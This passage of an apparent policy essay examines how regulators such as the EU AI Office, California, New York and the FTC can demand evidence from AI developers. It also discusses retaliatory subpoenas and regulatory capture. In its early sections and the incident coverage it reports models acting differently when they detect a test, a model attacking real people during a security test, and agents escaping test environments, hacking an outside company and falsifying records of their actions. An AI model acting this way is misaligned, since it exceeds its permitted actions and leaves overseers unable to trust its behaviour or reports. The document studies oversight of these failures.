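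A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which peralice (2026) calls very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this pattern. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line also hinted at what the test measured. The previous version of the model barely reacted to it.

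If knowing what a test is for affects a model's answers more than knowing that it is being tested, an overseer who can choose questions freely has some advantage, since varying them makes their purpose harder to guess. A model can often guess anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

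Access to a model's internals may also help with this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They knew which change in behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know this.

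During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations.

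Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and an auditor who wants to confirm it needs records of ordinary use. A random sample of recent transcripts would show what the model did when no auditor was asking questions. The company holds those transcripts, so the auditor needs a way to obtain them and check that the set is complete and unaltered.

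## Legal powers to demand evidence from AI developers

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR needed OpenAI's consent for every extra transcript. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand evidence from companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) and fine companies that refuse. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work. In the United States, several states have passed laws that list what developers must report. Investigators have also used subpoenas, a much older tool that is not limited to such a list.

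### Required documents and "any additional information"

The European Commission can escalate from requesting information, to evaluating the model, to ordering the company to act (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The first step relies partly on a fixed list of documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require the provider to draw up. Article 53 requires nearly all providers to produce a technical file on how they trained and tested the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

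Providers know this list in advance and write the documents themselves. Many have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to meet the duties, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the code specifies the stages at which a provider must disclose information, but not what is relevant or how to describe it. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refused some dangerous requests. OpenAI made the cautious choice to count these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task, and disclosed that it had done so. Another company could count refusals as failures, report a less capable model, and still have filed the required document.

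Article 91 also gives the Commission an open power to request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This could include incident logs, meeting minutes, or a register of every safety test the company started. Such a register would make it harder for the company to hide a bad result by not reporting the test.

Article 91 still limits what the Commission can demand. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission can't name the transcripts of an experiment it doesn't know about, although it could ask for a list of all experiments in a given month. Article 91 also covers only the provider, so the Commission can't use it to demand billing records from the provider's cloud company. Most of the outside records that could expose a false answer are therefore unavailable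 unless their owners volunteer them.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The dialogue can help the office learn which records exist. It also lets the provider anticipate the request, which would give a provider that intended to falsify records more time to do it.

### Testing the model directly

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission start the second step on two grounds. The first is that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The second is a need to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office can act without an alert, although Christoph describes the alert as the trigger. The second ground doesn't require an earlier request for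 documents either. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the board of national representatives.

For an evaluation, the Commission may request access to a model through an API, the interface through which other software sends the model inputs and receives its answers. It may also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees, as long as it is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

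That last condition is open to dispute. A provider could reasonably object to handing over its weights for a bias test, since Goyal and colleagues found that extra test cases help more than access to weights in such tests. An auditor looking for substituted answers would have a stronger case for demanding the weights.

The regulation also lets the Commission order a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This would stop a company from watching the evaluators' questions, as Meta reportedly did with Japanese regulators' searches. A legal order is easier to apply to a large model than the encryption that Godinot and colleagues propose. However, the evaluators would have to check that logging was off, and the model itself could still recognise a test.

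The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Few people outside the companies have experience with frontier models, and many of those who do gained it under agreements with the developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude people with such agreements. Providers may object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

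According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, eight days after the powers themselves.

### Orders, fines and inspections

In the third step, under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In an emergency, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

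Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% ceiling to companies that don't answer a request, deny access, or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph gives a 1% ceiling for not answering or denying access, but that figure belongs to Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. If the fine for a false answer were lower than the fine for the breach it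 conceals, companies would have an incentive to lie.

Unlike these three articles, Article 75a, which an amendment added to the Act in July 2026, lets officials inspect a company on site. They may enter its premises, examine and copy its books and data, ask staff for explanations and record their answers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. They can also seal rooms and records.

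Article 75a applies to AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around models. According to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, it covers both systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and the administration of justice.

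ChatGPT probably belongs to the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. An experimental model that OpenAI has not built into any product would be harder to place in that group. Inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in San Francisco. Inspectors could copy files in a Dublin office, but if an incident happened in a San Francisco laboratory, they couldn't inspect it.

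| Step | What the law settles beforehand | What the Commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | The documentation every provider must keep | Which further information it needs to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The two grounds for starting one | The tests, the experts and the access level |
| Measures (Article 93) | The kinds of order it can give | How far a provider must reduce a risk |
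| Inspection (Article 75a) | Certain AI systems, and premises in the EU | Which relevant books, data and staff to examine |

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

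In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but can be fined for a false answer. The Commission seems to be treating AI developers similarly. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company for ignoring that one. The IRS takes similar intermediate steps before it issues a summons.

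Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she didn't name the developers. The Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal dialogue saves effort, but a company that gives misleading answers there probably doesn't risk the fine it would face for misleading replies to a formal request.

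The requests to leading developers covered three subjects. The first was security, including how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The second was how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The third was how they monitor the use of a model after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

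Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This resembles the IRS's search for people who filed no return, because anyone can see that a public document is missing. Outsiders cannot see a flaw in a company's test environment as easily.

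As Virkkunen described them, the questions on security and monitoring mainly ask companies to explain their own practices. Companies answer under threat of a fine, but to verify the answers, the AI Office would need underlying records, such as logs from the test environments, or an evaluation of its own.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the report in The Next Web, which had not verified the report independently. Virkkunen listed the same three subjects in Dublin on October 14 as she had in August, so these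 requests may have been part of the August round.

When a developer's evidence is incomplete, the AI Office can demand more, which METR could not do. If the developer's replies are also insufficient, the Office has one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Both companies were running tests when their agents broke out, and nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that no customer could use.

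One reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's systems were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an escape that OpenAI did not plan. Another reply is that OpenAI's flagship model also took part, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But that model supplied few of the agents, and it was also in a test.

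The last reply is better, at least as a defence of the requests. Article 91 only requires that the information be necessary to assess compliance. OpenAI has duties to secure the models it sells, and if it relies on the same staff and the same kind of test environment to secure both released and unreleased models, then a breakout by an unreleased model is evidence about how well the released ones are protected. This argument would support a demand for the incident logs, but it gives less support to a fine for the breakout itself or to an evaluation of the research model.

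No EU court has ruled on the question. If the lawyers who read the exemption broadly are right, a developer's most dangerous work could be beyond the AI Office's reach because it was done before release, even if the developer didn't choose the timing for that reason. The Commission's powers over released models, however broad, might not cover that work.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control over models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do and whether AI might improve itself. It could ask the Commission to request information, or it could issue an alert that would support an evaluation.

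### Tips from staff and teams inside laboratories

The AI Office needs leads before it can ask specific questions. It has launched a tool for whistleblowers, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. A tip from an engineer could let the Office request the log of a particular server on a particular night instead of "your containment policies". The company would then gain less from answering truthfully but vaguely.

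A whistleblower risks more than a rejected job applicant does by complaining about a hiring tool. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation, but an employee in California can't be sure it will protect their job.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Like resident bank examiners, such teams could notice things that nobody thought to ask about. An evaluation under Article 92 can already give outsiders the same access as employees, but each request needs a stated purpose and a deadline. A permanent team would probably need either the company's consent or a new law.

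The AI Office is studying a related idea called "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with employee-like access over an extended period. Its *Call for participants*, which the European Commission published on November 27, 2026, invited experts to a January workshop on the subject. So far, the AI Office has only raised questions for the workshop, including how evaluators could widen the scope during their work, who would settle disputes about scope, and on what grounds a company could redact the report. METR had to negotiate all three with OpenAI.

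Martino Lena thinks access alone won't be enough, because companies would still decide which of their judgements are worth disclosing. She proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where a company must make such judgements, such as when to stop testing. Companies would have to explain what they decided at each point but could still decide as they liked. The list would be another fixed menu, but the regulator would write it. The office could use it to see where to ask follow-up questions, which would help because an open power depends on knowing what to ask.

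### What American states make developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to Article 91. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an authority within 24 hours.

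The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers four cases:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

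The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can fall outside these four cases. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, but nobody has reported an injury, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The fourth case is the most likely to apply, since some of the agents falsified records of what they did. But OpenAI could argue that small falsifications did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, although a hacking exercise is not obviously such a test. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident fits one of these cases, much as employers in New York City decide whether the law on hiring tools covers them.

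California's definition makes it clear what a company must report, and officials don't have to read through hundreds of trivial faults. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim's account might reveal one that the developer left out.

SB 53 also applies to the internal use of unreleased models, which the EU Act may not cover. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state receives only this summary, which the developer writes, and SB 53 itself gives the emergency office no power to demand the transcripts behind it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, has separate powers to issue subpoenas.

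New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have helped with the incidents of 2026.

Illinois has added a requirement that an outside auditor check what the developer has written. SB 53's reports and summaries involve no such check. The Gujarat experiment suggests that much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. An AI auditor who relies on the developer for the next contract would face the same temptation as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whatever the law requires the audit to cover.

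The federal government has made a broader demand for incident reports. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately notify it of incidents and fix them. The announcement followed what the administration called "fraudulent" use of government systems by Anthropic.

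### Subpoenas with no list

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are subpoenas that an agency can issue before it has sued anyone. Curi reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each is more than 50 pages long. The FTC is seeking documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. It also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

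The FTC wrote these lists for two particular companies after the incidents, so neither could have prepared its records around them in June. Testimony also lets an investigator follow up on a vague answer immediately, which Article 91 does not. The demands to other organisations could produce outside records, which Article 91 can't compel. If an evaluator or contractor kept its own copy of a transcript, a developer would take a much greater risk by altering the original.

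The FTC has wide freedom to choose what evidence to demand, but it can't investigate AI safety in general. Its consumer protection powers cover unfair or deceptive business practices. This may explain why it wants marketing materials along with incident records. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own logs showed repeated escapes, the two together could support a case for deception. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that ran the same risky experiments but made no claims about them, unless the FTC could show that the experiments unfairly harmed consumers.

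*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The FTC had announced its investigation two weeks before it sent the subpoenas. This gave the companies time to find and preserve their records, but it would also have given a dishonest company time to change them.

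States can use similar tools. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in 2026. On the day of the FTC's demands, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. A lawsuit also lets states obtain documents through the exchange of evidence before trial. A developer may therefore face overlapping requests from officials who each apply a different law.

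A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 is still pending in Congress. Until a law like that passes, federal investigators have to investigate AI incidents using powers that Congress created for other purposes.

### Terms, penalties and staff

The table compares the main regimes. The fines are maximums.

| Regime | Who defines the request | Deadline | Penalty for false answers | Who reads the answers |
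|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Act for standard documents, the Commission for the rest | Set in each request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature | 15 days for most incidents | $1 million per violation | The emergency services office |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The legislature | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A new office in the financial regulator |
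| FTC demand | The FTC | Set in each demand, often negotiable | Criminal prosecution for knowingly false statements | Mainly lawyers and economists |

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. If Alphabet thought a false answer had a 1% chance of being discovered, its expected fine would be about €90 million at the EU maximum and $10,000 at California's. A large developer could treat $10,000 as trivial, although it would still have to worry about its reputation and lawsuits. The FTC can threaten individuals with prison through the Justice Department, and that threat may matter more to an executive than a fine the company pays.

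California gives developers a fixed 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that searches its logs less often can discover and report incidents later. The Commission instead sets a deadline for each request and may extend it if the provider gives good reasons. This leaves room for delay, but it lets the Commission allow more time for millions of transcripts than for a policy document.

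The AI Office is small for this work. Stan reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and can hire outside experts.

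Even so, 36 people would struggle to read everything a full answer might contain. METR's investigators did not have time to absorb all the analysis of the transcripts from a single incident. If every leading developer sent the AI Office that much material, the office would have to choose which answers to check and accept the rest largely on trust.

By early December 2026, these powers had produced little public information. The Commission had not announced any evaluations under Article 92 or fines under the Act, and it had not published the companies' answers. The FTC had not announced any findings from its subpoenas. METR had no power to compel companies to provide evidence, but it agreed its terms with OpenAI in late July and published detailed findings within weeks.

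The comparison favours METR partly because investigators with legal powers usually keep evidence confidential while a case is open. A company may also have fixed its test environments after a request without anyone announcing it. The Commission was also slow to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but did not issue its first fine under the Act, against X, until December 2025.

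## How open-ended investigative powers fail and what limits them

An agency that can demand any document can use the demand itself as a punishment. Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the media, accused two states and the FTC of doing this, and US judges found each time that the accusation was probably right.

### Demands as retaliation

In November 2023, Media Matters reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Within days, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri were investigating Media Matters. Texas demanded records of the group's spending, reporting process and communications with possible sources at X.

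Federal courts blocked both states' demands. In May 2025, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the block on Texas in *Media Matters v. Paxton*, citing "uncontested evidence" of a retaliatory motive, according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters*. Judges Edwards and Henderson both agreed with the result, but Courthouse News reports that Edwards counted the campaign of retaliation as a harm in itself, while Henderson relied only on the damage to the group's professional ties.

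The FTC had sent its own demand ten days before that ruling. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the 16-page demand covered 20 categories of information, including budgets, Media Matters' methods for judging news sources, and the data and code behind its studies. The law requires the FTC to state what violation it suspects, but the demand did not. The FTC attached a general resolution, older than the article about X, that authorised staff to investigate any breach of any rule the FTC enforces. The FTC added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

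The FTC never asked a court to enforce the demand, but the demand still led other groups to stop working with Media Matters, and Media Matters to hold back from reporting on conditions the FTC had imposed on a merger. Recipients normally can't challenge a demand until the agency goes to court. The D.C. Circuit made an exception because the harm had already begun, and in October 2025 it voted two to one to keep in place a district judge's August order blocking the demand.

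The evidence of motive was circumstantial. While seeking to become FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He then hired people who had publicly insulted Media Matters. The majority also counted the breadth of the demand and the lack of an explanation against the FTC, but stressed that its ruling was preliminary and that the facts were unusual.

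Judge Walker noted in dissent that the demand was one of 17 in an antitrust investigation of advertiser boycotts, and that the record contained no earlier statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker. The majority answered that the FTC had not shown that the other 16 demands were as broad. Comparing demands in this way is a useful test of any open power, because an agency with an honest purpose should be able to show that it asked similar organisations for similar things.

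No court made a final ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated. In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand for documents. It said it no longer needed them because of a settlement with three advertising agencies, according to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026). Media Matters told the court that the FTC seemed to be avoiding an adverse decision, as MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters* reports. The two sides settled on May 4. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised never to send it a similar demand and confirmed in writing that Media Matters was not a target.

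The D.C. Circuit called the facts unique, but judges have since stopped other agencies and investigations. Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge blocked an early review of the television network ABC's broadcast licences because it risked punishing protected speech. An agency that loses in court over a demand can also try another approach. Techdirt, a fierce critic of the FTC, reports that the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a court found its investigation of the group unconstitutional.

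Even a fixed list would not prevent retaliation, because an agency limited to a checklist can still choose whom to inspect and how often. The list would only have kept the FTC away from the group's sources and budgets. Courts can also act earlier than they once did. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey subpoena for a religious nonprofit's donor information caused an immediate injury, so the nonprofit could sue, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of demands that burden speech or association. The ruling would probably be less help to an AI developer that wanted to withhold its incident logs.

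### What is known about METR's place in the FTC inquiry

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and what *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) calls "a prominent safety watchdog". The FTC plans to request information from METR, according to a CBS News report cited in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). None of these reports gives the FTC's reason, and the agency declined to comment further when it confirmed its first subpoenas in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

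An official also told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had opened the inquiry before the Hugging Face incident. If so, METR's investigation of that incident can't have prompted the inquiry, although the FTC could have added METR later. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, as of October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies known to have received demands for documents. People at other AI companies had received demands to testify, but the FTC didn't name them.

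The FTC could want METR as a witness. METR has read raw reasoning from internal models at several companies, and its drafts and notes would help the FTC check what those companies hand over. The FTC could also be asking whether METR's own public statements misled anyone. No public evidence favours either explanation. A written demand to METR would reveal more, because the law requires such a demand to state the suspected violation. A request for notes from the OpenAI investigation would suggest that METR is a witness, while a request for information about its funding, friendships and contacts with journalists would look more like the demand to Media Matters.

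Companies may show evaluators less if they expect the FTC to obtain what they share. This would quickly affect METR, because it depends on invitations from companies.

### Different examiners at the same bank

An open power can also lead to unequal treatment even when nobody has a bad motive. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied US banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining. The examiners alternate on a schedule, typically every 12 or 18 months, so the economists could compare how the two sets of examiners treated the same bank under the same rules.

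Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners. A change of examiner doesn't make loans go bad, so banks had probably been slower to admit some losses under state examiners.

The leniency seems to have done harm. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid, though the schedule did not randomise leniency itself. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to their resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

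Both sets of examiners had the same rulebook and rating scale, so common rules alone don't produce consistent judgements. An overseer could replace judgement with fixed pass marks, but a pass mark for the quality of a bank's management would probably measure its paperwork. Having examiners take turns is a partial remedy, because a lenient examiner knows that a stricter one will soon read the same files. However, a bank that knows the schedule can delay an awkward disclosure until the lenient examiner's turn.

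Inconsistency would be harder to detect in AI oversight. Agarwal and colleagues could compare thousands of examinations, but an AI developer assigned a strict team may have only one or two competitors to compare itself with. An overseer could measure inconsistency by having two teams independently rate the same incident file.

### Relying on the company to explain its evidence

An overseer with full legal powers can't use them effectively if it doesn't understand what it receives. Suppose an official demands the logs of a training run. The files are full of internal names, so the official asks the company's engineers to explain them. Their explanation shapes the official's next request, and after a few rounds the company is in effect choosing the evidence, even if the engineers never lie. The official also has a reason to avoid annoying the engineers, because he or she will need their help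 again.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. It could demand any test result before it approved the aircraft, but it had delegated many checks to Boeing employees and relied on the company to describe MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing extended the software to work at lower speeds without telling the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn. The group could have asked about this, but it had no reason to think anything had changed, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted deceiving the group.

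Overseers can also be captured, meaning that they come to see things as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about their supervision of banks. One said they saw capture set in within three weeks on the job. Gyges worries that METR's social ties to AI developers could have the same effect.

But if the AI Office excluded everyone who had worked at a frontier developer, it would lose many of the people who could tell a routine log from an alarming one. Companies can also capture the people who write a fixed list, as Barr feared when the Fed invited banks to comment on its stress tests. Outsiders can at least criticise a weak list because it is public, whereas they can't see which questions a friendly examiner decided not to ask.

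An overseer needs its own way of reading the evidence. METR, for example, relied mainly on an OpenAI model to read the files. An overseer could also have another company's model read a sample of the same files, and could then investigate where the two readings differ.

### Costs and leaks

Broad requests are expensive even when the company has done nothing wrong. The RAND study *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012) found that large companies typically spent about $18,000 per gigabyte to produce electronic documents for lawsuits, nearly three-quarters of it on review by lawyers. At that rate, a terabyte would cost $18 million. AI has probably made the review much cheaper. Curi reports that Anthropic still warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

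A frontier developer can answer a long FTC demand more easily than a small nonprofit can. Media Matters told the court that the FTC's demand had made it harder to keep staff and had reduced its research. If the FTC sent METR a demand as long as the ones it sent to the two developers, METR's researchers might have to stop evaluating models to answer it.

A broad request also burdens the overseer, which has to read the reply. A company that wants to hide one damaging file can comply in full by handing it over among a million harmless ones. A narrower request would sometimes be more likely to expose the file.

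Information that overseers collect can leak. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that hackers had broken into its email, including messages with sensitive information about banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly limited the information they sent to the office electronically. The breach made supervision harder, although the office's legal powers had not changed.

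With AI, the most serious leak would be of a model's weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts and identified seven risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. These include theft, tampering with the model, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access because of such concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google supported the study. It doesn't cover government regulators, but a regulator's copy of the weights would be just as valuable to thieves.

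An overseer rarely needs its own copy of the model, though, because it can test the model on the developer's computers, with permissions that expire when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, including limiting access to what each evaluator needs. But someone has to decide beforehand what the evaluator needs, which brings back part of the fixed list. Working on the developer's computers also makes it easier for the developer to monitor the evaluator's questions, unless the overseer can order the developer not to, as the Commission can.

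The security argument is strongest for model weights and weakest for records such as board minutes, which would rarely help a thief build a model. A developer that cites the risk of theft when it refuses to show its minutes probably has another motive.

### What courts require of a demand

US courts give agencies wide freedom to investigate. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC had required salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying an order against price fixing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, ruling that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to be assured that it isn't. But the agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

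*United States v. Powell* (1964) concerned tax returns that the IRS had already examined once and could reopen only for fraud. The Supreme Court didn't require the IRS to show probable cause to suspect fraud. The IRS had to show four things:

- Its investigation had a legitimate purpose.
- The records might be relevant to that purpose.
- It did not already have the information.
- It had followed the required procedures.

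The Court added that judges should not enforce a summons meant to harass a taxpayer or pressure them in another dispute. *United States v. Clarke* (2014) later held that a taxpayer who wants to question IRS agents about their motives must first point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. Media Matters had such facts about the FTC because officials had expressed their hostility publicly, but it would be much harder to catch officials who retaliated and kept their motives private.

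American courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena and almost never block one beforehand, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group.

EU courts look more closely at the agency's reasons. Article 91 of the AI Act requires a request to state its purpose and be necessary, and the general principle of proportionality limits the burden to what the inquiry justifies. The Court of Justice has enforced similar duties in competition cases. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), it annulled a demand for information from a cement maker because the Commission still described the suspected offence too vaguely more than two years after its first inspections.

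Courts can also apply proportionality to how officials read evidence. In 2020 the Commission demanded every Facebook document that contained certain search terms, which would have included employees' private messages. The president of the EU's General Court ordered that sensitive personal documents unrelated to the business go into a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them, with the company's lawyers present, before deciding which ones to put on file.

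The Court of Justice set another limit in *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel. The Commission can make a company state facts and hand over documents, even incriminating ones, but it cannot force the company to admit the offence. The court based this rule on the general rights of the defence, so the rule would probably apply to AI developers too. The AI Office could ask which agents left a test environment and when staff found out, but it could not demand an answer to "Why did you fail to secure your model?" In the United States, executives who testify to the FTC have a privilege against self-incrimination, but companies do not.

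Each of these limits makes the overseer settle something before it asks, and a dishonest company can try to exploit that.

| Limit | What the overseer must settle first | How a dishonest company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Definite and relevant demands (*Morton Salt*) | A description of the records | Read the description so narrowly that the worst records fall outside it |
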